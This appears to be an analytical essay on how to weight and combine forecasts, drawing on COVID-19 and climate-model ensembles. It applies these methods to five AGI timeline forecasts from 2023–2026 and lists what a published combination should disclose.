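During the COVID-19 pandemic, dozens of teams sent weekly forecasts to the US COVID-19 Forecast Hub, which combined them for the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention. The teams used different models but relied on much the same data on reported cases and deaths. They had far more scored forecasts than anyone has for AI. A team that covered all 50 states produced about 2,000 scores in twelve weeks, although many of those scores reflected the same national wave.

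Ray, Brooks and colleagues (2022), in *Comparing trained and untrained probabilistic ensemble forecasts of COVID-19 cases and deaths*, compared an equal-weight median of all the forecasts with weights trained on past performance. Their main trained method chose the ten teams with the lowest errors over the previous twelve weeks and weighted them by

*w*ᵢ ∝ exp(−*θr*ᵢ),

where *r*ᵢ is a team's error relative to a simple baseline. If *θ* is 0, all ten have equal weight, and a larger *θ* moves weight towards the most accurate. Ray and colleagues reset *θ* every week to whatever would have worked best over the previous twelve.

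During development, trained weights did better than the equal-weight median for both cases and deaths. The method was then fixed and tested on new forecasts from May 2021 to March 2022. Trained weights beat the median for US deaths in nearly every week, but they did worse for US cases and for both cases and deaths in Europe.

Deaths follow cases by a few weeks, so a good model could use recent cases to predict a turning point in deaths, and the same few teams remained among the best at forecasting deaths. There was no similar early signal for changes in cases. In July 2021, only one model, Karlen-pypm, predicted the rapid growth of the Delta wave, and it had by far the best scores. It then predicted more growth as the wave faded, and within weeks its scores were the worst. The trained weights shifted towards this model just as it began to fail. Much the same happened with a different model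 in the Omicron wave of January 2022.

A performance-weighted AI forecast could go wrong in the same way if progress slowed after a year of rapid gains. The COVID-19 hub had new scores every week and could correct such a mistake within a month or two, but someone forecasting AGI might not discover it for years.

The European failure probably had a more mundane cause. About half the models covered only a few countries, so in many places few of the ten best had made a forecast. The records of people who forecast AI have similar gaps.

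### Climate models and the cost of wrong weights

Climate projections are the closest parallel to AI timelines, because nobody can observe either outcome yet. Researchers projecting the climate of 2100 can score their models only against the climate so far. The models also share code and assumptions, so some are closely related.

In 2017 Reto Knutti and colleagues proposed weights that deal with both problems:

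*w*ᵢ ∝ exp(−*D*ᵢ²/*σ*_D²) / [1 + Σⱼ exp(−*S*ᵢⱼ²/*σ*_S²)], with *j* running over the other models.

*D*ᵢ is the distance between model *i* and the observed climate, so the numerator gives more weight to accurate models. *S*ᵢⱼ is the distance between models *i* and *j*, so the denominator divides weight among models that behave alike. The two *σ* values set how close a model must be to the observations to count as accurate, and how close two models must be to count as alike.

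Suppose two models are near-copies and a third is unrelated to them. If all three match the observations equally well, the copies get 25% of the weight each and the third model gets 50%. If each copy's distance from the observations is half of *σ*_D and the third model's is *σ*_D, the third gets 32%. Without the correction for similarity, it would get 19%.

Knutti and colleagues applied this weighting to Arctic sea ice, and the weighted projection showed a faster decline and a narrower spread than the equally weighted one. To test the method, they treated each model in turn as the real world and checked how well the weighted projection of the other models predicted its future.

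An analyst could do something similar with AI timelines by treating one forecaster's full set of predictions as true and checking whether forecasters who agree with it about the next few years also agree with it about AGI. There is less reason to expect this than with climate models, because the same physical equations produce a climate model's simulations of the past and the future, while a forecaster's view of next year's test scores may have little to do with their date for AGI. In the 2022 tournament, short-run accuracy was almost unrelated to long-run risk estimates.

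In 2010 Andreas Weigel, Knutti and colleagues showed that the right weights improve on equal weights, but that wrong weights can do more harm than the right ones do good, especially when much of the outcome is unpredictable.

If two unbiased forecasters have optimal weights of 2/3 and 1/3, reversing the weights puts them twice as far from the optimum as equal weights are. The added error variance rises with the square of that distance, so reversed weights add four times as much as equal weights do. Compared with equal weights, reversed weights therefore increase error variance by three times as much as optimal weights reduce it. This holds for any pair of unequal optimal weights and any correlation between the forecasters' errors.

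Someone choosing between the right weights and their reverse therefore gains on average only if they are more than 75% sure which forecaster is better. It is hard to be that sure when comparing AI experts with superforecasters, because the experts' lead on the AI questions of 2022 rests on four related outcomes.

### Credit for correcting the others

A forecaster can improve a group's average even if their own forecasts are poor. In 2015 David Budescu and Eva Chen proposed contribution weights, which score each person by how much worse the crowd's forecast becomes without them. The method drops anyone whose average contribution is negative and weights the rest in proportion to their contributions. In their test on 1,233 people forecasting current events, it beat both equal weights and weights based on individual accuracy.

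Kim, Ray and Reich (2024), in *Beyond forecast leaderboards*, applied the same idea to COVID-19 models. For single-number forecasts combined with equal weights, forecaster *i*'s contribution on one question is

(squared error of the average without *i*) − (squared error of the average with *i*).

A forecaster contributes more if their own errors are small, if those errors offset the others', and if the others' errors are similar to one another. For example, three AI forecasters might give dates that turn out to be 6 years early, 4 years early and 8 years late.

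| Forecaster's error | Contribution | Inverse-error weight | Contribution weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 years early | 3.6 | 0.26 | 0.12 |
| 4 years early | 0.6 | 0.59 | 0.02 |
| 8 years late | 24.6 | 0.15 | 0.86 |

The least accurate forecaster contributes most, because without them the average would be five years early instead of eight months. Something similar happened with November 2021 forecasts of deaths in Massachusetts. The CovidAnalytics-DELPHI model had an error score of 123 four weeks ahead, against 20 and 39 for two others. Yet it mattered more to the combination than either of the others, because it was the only model that predicted too many deaths.

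Contribution scores therefore suit forecasters who share information, since they give little credit for repeating what others have said, but they are risky after only a few questions. In the example, contribution weights would have produced a date six years late, far worse than the date from equal weights. A contribution score measures how useful a forecaster is at their current weight, here one third, and the same forecaster may be much less useful at a weight of 0.86. Contribution weights would also go mainly to the boldest forecasters if the few resolved AI questions all turned out higher than most people expected.

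### Shrinkage

A safer way to use a short record is to move only part of the way from equal weights. With *N* forecasters and an estimated weight *ŵ*ᵢ for each, shrinkage gives

*w*ᵢ = *λ*/*N* + (1 − *λ*)*ŵ*ᵢ.

When *λ* is 1, the forecasters get equal weights, and when it is 0, they keep the weights estimated from their records. If the estimated weights for two forecasters are 0.8 and 0.2, a *λ* of one half changes them to 0.65 and 0.35.

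Shrinkage can beat both of the methods it combines. For the same two forecasters, whose errors are uncorrelated with variances of 1 and 2, the table below shows how much error variance each method adds to the minimum of 0.667. It uses the same large-sample approximation for estimated weights as before.

| Past questions | Equal weights | Estimated weights | Halfway between |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.083 | 0.167 | 0.063 |
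| 8 | 0.083 | 0.083 | 0.042 |
| 20 | 0.083 | 0.033 | 0.029 |
| 40 | 0.083 | 0.017 | 0.025 |

Setting weights halfway between equal weights and those estimated from past performance works best until the track record is long enough to make the estimates reliable. The compromise helps most when the two methods are about equally good, because their errors then have different causes and partly cancel.

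The COVID-19 hub tried a form of shrinkage that limited each team's weight. In tests on past forecasts of US cases, Ray and colleagues found large improvements, with the best results at limits of about 0.2 or 0.3. Most of the gain came near the peaks of waves, where the ensemble without a limit had relied too heavily on one model. A limit of 0.1, which gave the ten best teams equal weights, did not help. For deaths, limits of 0.3 or more made little difference because a team's weight rarely exceeded that level. The hub adopted a limit of 0.3 in January 2022.

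Shrinkage helps less when the forecasters' errors are highly correlated and one forecaster is clearly better. In the earlier example with a correlation of 0.9, the better forecaster alone beat equal weights, and the optimal weights were even more unequal than that. Soule therefore argues for widening the differences between weights when errors are correlated. This is sound if the forecasters are ranked correctly, but a short record of AI forecasts gives little assurance that they are.

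### A few good forecasters, or one common correlation

Another compromise is to keep only the forecasters with the best records and average their forecasts with equal weight. Soule describes a 2014 study by Mannes and colleagues that recommended keeping the best five. With this method, nobody has to decide whether the best forecaster deserves 30% or 40% of the weight, but it excludes the sixth forecaster, who may be just as good as the fifth.

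Selection has worked best with large pools. The Good Judgment Project, which identified the superforecasters, effectively gave 98% of its participants zero weight. If only six AI forecasts remain after grouping, choosing five removes just one, while choosing two or three loses much of the benefit of averaging.

Soule, Grushka-Cockayne and Merrick designed the common-correlation heuristic in *A Heuristic for Combining Correlated Experts When There Are Few Data* for short records. If forecaster *i*'s typical error is *σ*ᵢ and every pair of forecasters has the same correlation *ρ*, the optimal weights follow from the formula for the covariance matrix:

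*w*ᵢ ∝ (1/*σ*ᵢ) × [1/*σ*ᵢ − *c* Σⱼ (1/*σ*ⱼ)], where *c* = *ρ* / [1 + (*N* − 1)*ρ*].

Here *j* runs over all *N* forecasters, and setting *ρ* to 0 gives ordinary inverse-error weights. Suppose one of five forecasters has an error variance of 1 and the other four each have 2.

| Common correlation | Weight of the best forecaster | Weight of each of the others |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.33 | 0.17 |
| 0.3 | 0.48 | 0.13 |
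| 0.6 | 0.78 | 0.05 |

Assuming a higher correlation between forecasters gives the best one more weight. Soule prefers a deliberately cautious value of 0.3, which is below the median correlations between pairs of forecasters in his economic data (0.32 to 0.98).

Soule compared these methods in simulations with correlated forecasters and eight past questions. The percentages show how much each method reduced the average forecaster's absolute error and how often it did worse than a simple average.

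| Method | Reduction, 3 forecasters | Worse than simple average | Reduction, 10 forecasters | Worse than simple average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simple average | 17% | – | 23% | – |
| Best five, equally weighted | – | – | 33% | 34% |
| Common correlation of 0.3 | 24% | 40% | 40% | 32% |
| Same, but only if skills clearly differ | 24% | 15% | 40% | 16% |

The last method uses the simple average unless at least one forecaster passes a strict critical skill ratio. This halves the risk of doing worse and loses almost no accuracy. But the simulated forecasters often differed enormously in skill, so the gains would be smaller for a group whose members have similar records.

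The heuristic also assumes the same correlation between every pair of forecasters, so it doesn't account for which ones rely on the same source. If two of three equally accurate forecasters copy the same report, it gives each of the three a third of the weight. Anyone using it for AI timelines would have to group the forecasts by source before applying it to the groups.

With more data, researchers don't need to assume a single correlation. Trick, Jäkel and Rothkopf (2026) modelled each forecaster's skill and each question's difficulty in *Bayesian combination of correlated subjective probability estimates*, which also accounts for the correlations between people's answers. Their method produced better Brier scores than related methods, including ones that treated forecasters as independent and became overconfident. Their data covered 85 forecasters and 180 questions, many more questions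 than any group of AI timeline forecasters has answered in common.

### Where the gains came from

The success of performance weights depended most on whether the panel included someone with excellent calibration, and less on how many forecasters it had. Among Cooke and colleagues' 49 studies, the typical advantage of performance weights was a factor of 2.1 if the best expert's statistical accuracy was above 0.5, and only 1.2 otherwise. In Colson and Cooke's 33 studies, neither the number of experts nor the number of calibration questions was significantly related to how well the weights did on new questions.

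Weighting by performance also helped only when the differences between forecasters lasted. Trained weights worked for the teams forecasting US deaths, whose differences did last. Among the teams forecasting US cases, the differences were large but kept changing, and following the latest leader was less accurate than weighting all the teams equally. Limiting how far the weights could move recovered much of the lost accuracy.

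In all these successes, researchers tested the weights on questions much like the ones used to set them. Cooke's panels answered more calibration questions, and the COVID-19 teams forecast the next few weeks of the same epidemic. The climate researchers extrapolated further, but they could test the results only inside their own models.

AI timeline forecasting meets each of these conditions poorly. Experts and superforecasters were nearly equally accurate overall in the 2022 tournament, and their relative views of AI progress have changed since. No common test has identified an exceptionally well-calibrated forecaster, and the available questions are mostly about short-term progress. Until a panel has answered a common set of well-chosen questions, results from other fields support at most small departures from equal weights, and only after grouping forecasts that share a source.

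## A worked combination of forecasts from 2026

This section combines five forecasts of AGI for 2030, 2040 and 2050 to see how much performance weights matter. The result is only an illustration, because one forecast is three years old, several of the probabilities come from fitted curves, and one forecast's probabilities for the later years are assumptions.

### Five forecasts, four events

| Forecast | What has to happen | When made |
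|---|---|---|
| LEAP experts | Most panel members agree that AI outperforms strong professionals at nearly all non-physical work | April–May 2026 |
| LEAP superforecasters | The same | April–May 2026 |
| Metaculus, general AI | One AI system meets four conditions, including robotic manipulation | July 2026 |
| Lifland and colleagues | AI can automate all white-collar work | November 2026 |
| AI researchers | Unaided machines do every task better and more cheaply than people | 2023 |

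LEAP's definition is the most detailed. The AI must be commercially available and outperform a 90th-percentile professional in every mainly non-physical occupation, on at least 90% of the useful non-physical tasks in that job. Running it may cost at most five times as much as the human labour. The Forecasting Research Institute asked when more than half of the panel will agree that such a system exists, not when it will exist. Someone who expects AGI in 2035, followed by ten years of disagreement about whether it has arrived, could reasonably answer 2045. A footnote to the same results describes the event differently, as AI outperforming *top* humans at the vast majority of non-physical work tasks, with no limit on cost.

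80,000 Hours finds the Metaculus definition both too strict and too lax. The definition requires general robotic abilities, which an AI wouldn't need for remote office work, but it doesn't require carrying out long projects or having new scientific ideas. An AI could therefore meet the definition and still be unable to do most remote jobs.

Lifland and colleagues' milestone is Top-Expert-Dominating AI (TED-AI), which *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) defines as an AI at least as good as top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks. This is a higher standard than LEAP's 90th percentile, so if the two groups agreed about AI progress, TED-AI should come later than LEAP's milestone, setting aside the time the panel takes to agree.

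The researchers' figures come from the 2023 survey by Grace and colleagues. AI Impacts has a newer survey, *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers*, whose subtitle includes the words "sooner than we thought". Researchers would therefore probably give earlier dates now, and anyone repeating this exercise should replace the 2023 figures. The newer survey is itself two years old, as Todd dates it to December 2024.

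The combination leaves out two other candidates. FutureSearch's chart of dates for automating most purely cognitive labour already includes Kokotajlo, Lifland and Metaculus, so adding it would count their views twice.

The other is AI Digest's survey of 2025 AI progress. Half of its respondents expected human-level machine intelligence by 2030 and 90% expected it by 2040, but these shares are not points on a probability curve. According to AI Futures Project's *Forecast how AI will progress in 2026*, the survey's aggregate is the median of the respondents' own medians. If every respondent's median were 2030, 100% would expect AGI by 2030, even though each gave it only a 50% chance.

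### From published figures to probabilities

LEAP's median expert gives an 80% chance that the panel will agree before 2100 that AGI exists. Assuming it does, the median expert gives a 25% chance that this happens by 2039, 50% by 2050 and 75% by 2065. Multiplying by 0.8 gives unconditional probabilities of 20%, 40% and 60%. These are approximate, because the median answers to two questions may come from different people. 2050 is too early to quote as the experts' median date for AGI, because their unconditional probability doesn't reach 50% until about 2057.

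The year 2040 falls just after the first of these points, and a straight line from that point to the second gives 22% by 2040. A gamma curve fitted to the three dates gives 3% by 2030. The superforecasters also gave 80%, with a conditional median of 2047. If their curve has the same shape as the experts', it implies 4% by 2030, 25% by 2040 and 45% by 2050.

The Metaculus median is 8 November 2030, so the probability by the end of that year is 51%. The middle half of the distribution runs from March 2028 to October 2036. A lognormal curve, in which the logarithm of the waiting time follows a bell curve, matches these dates closely and gives 82% by 2040 and 90% by 2050. A gamma curve fits slightly worse and gives 87% by 2040 and 96% by 2050.

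Lifland and colleagues put the chance of TED-AI before 2028 at 35–65%, a range that covers the views of six people. This section uses the midpoint, 50%. Their probability for 2030 must be higher, but how much higher is a guess. We use 70% by 2030, 85% by 2040 and 90% by 2050, which leaves some room for a long delay if TED-AI doesn't arrive early. They assume no substantial deliberate slowdown in their forecast for the earlier milestone, a superhuman AI researcher. If they assume the same for TED-AI, a 20% chance of a slowdown that rules out TED-AI before 2028 would reduce the 50% to 40%.

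The researchers gave a 10% chance of AGI by 2027 and a 50% chance by 2047, and a gamma curve through both points gives the probabilities for the other years. Correcting for the three years that have passed without AGI would lower the 2040 figure from 38% to 33%. The newer survey suggests that the researchers have instead raised their estimates, so the figure stays at 38%.

| Forecast | By 2030 | By 2040 | By 2050 |
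|---|---|---|---|
| LEAP experts | 3% | 22% | 40% |
| LEAP superforecasters | 4% | 25% | 45% |
| Metaculus | 51% | 82% | 90% |
| Lifland and colleagues (assumed) | 70% | 85% | 90% |
| AI researchers | 17% | 38% | 54% |

The forecasts fall into two camps. By 2040, two of them are above 80% and the other three are below 40%.

Differences in definition don't explain the gap between the Metaculus and LEAP forecasts well. Metaculus's definition requires robotics and LEAP's doesn't, which should make the Metaculus date later, but it is about 25 years earlier than the LEAP experts' unconditional median. The time the panel takes to agree could account for a few years of the gap. The date of the forecast doesn't explain much of it either, since 80,000 Hours had already reported a Metaculus median of 2033 in February 2026, before LEAP's survey.

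Who makes the forecast seems to matter more. The superforecasters in the 2022 tournament used the same definition as Metaculus and gave a 25% chance by 2048. Some of the difference from today's Metaculus forecast comes from four years of news, but 80,000 Hours also suspects that Metaculus attracts people unusually interested in AI.

### Choosing the weights

Inverse-error weights would need a set of resolved questions that all five groups had answered, and there isn't one. Todd's comparison is the closest thing to a common record, but it is only enough to rank the groups, not to measure how far apart they are in accuracy. That leaves rank-based weights, with each group weighted in proportion to one over its rank.

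Lifland and colleagues come first because Todd counts the AI 2027 scenario among the most accurate forecasts. The LEAP experts come second because Todd found that AI experts underestimated recent progress less than superforecasters did. Todd's comparison doesn't include Metaculus, so it gets the middle place. The superforecasters are fourth. The researchers are last, since their median date for AI solving a famous mathematics problem was 28 years too late.

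In the grouped version, the two LEAP forecasts share one vote because experts and superforecasters hardly differ in LEAP's latest survey. When asked how important AI will be by 2040 on a ten-level scale of technologies, experts gave 35% to the level of electricity and 24% to the level of agriculture, and superforecasters gave 34% and 23%. Both groups also answered the same question about the panel's future opinion, so any misunderstanding of it probably affects both forecasts. Separating the groups could be justified after the 2022 tournament, when they interpreted the same evidence differently.

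The last set of weights is halfway between the performance weights and equality.

| Forecast | Equal | Performance | One vote per group | Halfway |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LEAP experts | 0.200 | 0.219 | 0.125 | 0.209 |
| LEAP superforecasters | 0.200 | 0.109 | 0.125 | 0.155 |
| Metaculus | 0.200 | 0.146 | 0.250 | 0.173 |
| Lifland and colleagues | 0.200 | 0.438 | 0.250 | 0.319 |
| AI researchers | 0.200 | 0.088 | 0.250 | 0.144 |

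In a linear pool, the probabilities by 2040 are then, in per cent:

- Equal weights: (22 + 25 + 82 + 85 + 38) / 5 = 50.4
- Performance weights: 0.219 × 22 + 0.109 × 25 + 0.146 × 82 + 0.438 × 85 + 0.088 × 38 = 60.1
- One vote per group: [(22 + 25) / 2 + 82 + 85 + 38] / 4 = 57.1
- Halfway: (50.4 + 60.1) / 2 = 55.2

Performance weights raise the combined probability by almost ten points. About eight of those points come from the extra 0.238 of weight on Lifland and colleagues, whose forecast of 85% is 35 points above the average.

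### How secure is first place?

The case for ranking Lifland and colleagues first is weaker than a weight of 0.438 suggests. They rank first because of AI 2027, which wasn't their median forecast and was too slow in places. Todd notes that in AI 2027 the largest AI company was earning $38 billion a year by September 2026, when Anthropic was actually earning about $65 billion.

The group's model has since missed badly. Lifland and colleagues calculate from METR's report that AI has now sped up AI progress to 1.7 times its historical rate. Less than three months earlier, even the most aggressive version of their model, Kokotajlo's, had put the chance of a speed-up that large by November 2026 below 4%. Under Bayesian model averaging, this outcome alone could have removed most of the group's weight if the other four had forecast the same quantity and done better, but the five records include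 no comparable forecast from anyone else.

If the LEAP experts take first place and Lifland and colleagues second, the performance weights point the other way:

| Weights | By 2030 | By 2040 | By 2050 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equal | 29% | 50% | 64% |
| Performance | 41% | 60% | 71% |
| Performance, top two swapped | 26% | 46% | 60% |
| One vote per group | 35% | 57% | 69% |
| Halfway | 35% | 55% | 67% |

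So weighting by track record can move the 2040 figure up ten points or down four, depending on which of two plausible candidates ranks first. Moving halfway from equal weights to those weights narrows the range from 46–60% to 48–55%.

High performance weights also give a single piece of news more influence. In August, Kokotajlo gave a 23% chance of TED-AI by the end of 2027, according to a reader's comment on the AI Futures Project's site. Suppose the whole group held that view before METR's report, and that the chance of TED-AI arriving between 2028 and 2030, if it had not arrived by the end of 2027, was the same before the report as after. The group's earlier probability for 2030 would then have been 54%. The rise from 54% to 70% adds three points to the equally weighted probability by 2030 but seven points to the performance-weighted one. Kokotajlo was the most bullish member, so the real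 effect was probably larger.

The LEAP and Metaculus forecasts both predate that report. Nobody knows how much the report would have changed LEAP's forecasts. If both LEAP groups now gave dates five years earlier, the equally weighted probability by 2040 would rise from 50% to 54%.

### Changing the other choices

Leaving out one forecast at a time, with equal weights for the other four, gives:

| Forecast left out | By 2030 | By 2040 | By 2050 |
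|---|---|---|---|
| None | 29% | 50% | 64% |
| LEAP experts | 36% | 58% | 70% |
| LEAP superforecasters | 35% | 57% | 69% |
| Metaculus | 24% | 43% | 57% |
| Lifland and colleagues | 19% | 42% | 57% |
| AI researchers | 32% | 54% | 66% |

The assumed figures for Lifland and colleagues matter most for 2030. Starting from 35%, the low end of their published range, and spreading the remaining probability over later years in the same proportions gives an equally weighted result of 27% for 2030. Starting from 65%, the high end, gives 31%. Leaving the group out altogether changes the result much more.

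The pooling rule matters about as much as the choice of components. For 2030, the geometric mean of odds gives 19%, compared with 29% for the linear pool, because the two LEAP forecasts are close to zero. For 2040 it gives 52%, almost the same as the linear pool, and for 2050 it gives 69%.

The median gives 17%, 38% and 54%, which are the AI researchers' figures because theirs is the middle forecast for all three years. Using the median would therefore mean adopting the oldest of the five forecasts. Averaging the forecasters' median years gives 2043, while the linear pool reaches 50% around 2040.

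The type of fitted curve hardly matters here, as Adamczewski found with the researchers' survey. Replacing the lognormal curve for Metaculus with a gamma curve changes the equally weighted probability by one percentage point for both 2040 and 2050.

Changing the definition gives combined figures between 44% and 53% by 2040. Keeping only the three forecasts about non-physical or cognitive work (LEAP's two and the one by Lifland and colleagues) gives 44%. Using the researchers' answers about the automation of all occupations instead of all tasks gives 45%, because they expected only about an 11% chance of automating all occupations by 2040. Metaculus also has an easier question, about a "weakly general" AI, with a median of September 2027. Using it would raise the Metaculus probability from 82% to about 95% and the combined figure to 53%. Moving the LEAP panel's dates three years earlier, on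 the assumption that the panel will take that long to recognise AGI, also gives 53%.

Using an older forecast can change the combined figure as much as using a different definition. In October 2025 the Metaculus median for general AI was June 2033, and the upper quartile was June 2045 instead of October 2036. A lognormal curve through that median and upper quartile gives a 69% chance by 2040, which would reduce the combined figure to 48%.

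### Which choices move the answer most?

The forecasts from Metaculus and from Lifland and colleagues both moved to later dates in 2025 and to earlier dates in 2026. An analyst who suspects that Metaculus users follow the group's work might therefore give the two forecasts a single vote. If the two LEAP forecasts still share a vote, this lowers the combined probability by 2040 from 57% to 48%. If each LEAP forecast has its own vote, the combined probability is 42%. There is little direct evidence for treating Metaculus and the group as one vote, but checking how Metaculus moved in the weeks after each of the group's updates would provide some.

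Here are the ranges produced by varying one choice at a time:

| Choice | By 2030 | By 2040 | By 2050 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Performance weights, in either order, or equal weights | 26–41% | 46–60% | 60–71% |
| Grouping | 21–35% | 42–57% | 57–69% |
| Leaving out one forecast | 19–36% | 42–58% | 57–70% |
| Pooling rule (linear, odds or median) | 17–29% | 38–52% | 54–69% |
| Definition | 26–35% | 44–53% | 56–66% |

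The performance weights matter about as much here as how the forecasts are grouped or whether one is left out. The judgement forecasts in Epoch AI's 2023 review were closer together, and weights mattered much less there.

Nearly all of the disagreement is between the two camps, so the result of most weighting schemes depends mainly on the total weight given to the early camp, Metaculus and Lifland and colleagues. Equal weights give them 40%, one vote per group gives them 50%, and performance weights give them 58%, or 36% with the top two swapped. For 2040, the early camp's average is 84% and the other camp's is 28%. Adding 0.55 points to 28% for each percentage point of weight on the early camp reproduces the combined forecast under each of these weights to within about two points.

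None of the five forecasters gives a probability near 50% for AGI by 2040. The combined 50% comes almost entirely from averaging people who think AGI by then is very likely with people who think it is fairly unlikely. A planner might therefore do better to ask which camp is right than to argue about whether the LEAP experts should get a weight of 0.20 or 0.22. The track record offers little help in choosing between the camps, because Todd's ranking puts one member of the early camp first and the LEAP experts second, and leaves out the early camp's other member.

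### What a published combination should disclose

Readers can check most published combinations with a few questions, and a good one will answer them without being asked.

1. What exactly does each component forecast? The publisher should print every definition. "AGI" is not enough, and neither is a median date that depends on AGI arriving at all, such as LEAP's 2050.
2. When did the forecasters answer, and what important news have they not seen?
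3. How was the question put? Sarma and colleagues report that framing alone can move the answer by 10 to 15 years under a single definition.
4. Which probabilities did the forecasters state, and which did the analyst get by fitting a curve or making an assumption? In the example, only the LEAP experts' 2050 figure comes straight from published percentages.
5. Is each component one person's distribution, an average of distributions or a median of medians? A share of respondents is not a probability.
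6. What are the weights? If they depend on past accuracy, the publisher should list the resolved questions, say which forecasters answered them, and count questions settled by the same surprise only once.
7. Which forecasts share authors, data or a recent report, and do they get one vote or several?
8. What is the result with equal weights, with another pooling rule, and with each component left out in turn?
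9. Do the components cluster around the combined figure, or is it an average of two camps with nobody in the middle?

If there is time for only one question, the eighth is the most useful. Someone with the table of components can answer it in a few minutes, but if a publisher gives a single weighted date without that table, readers have to take the weights on trust.
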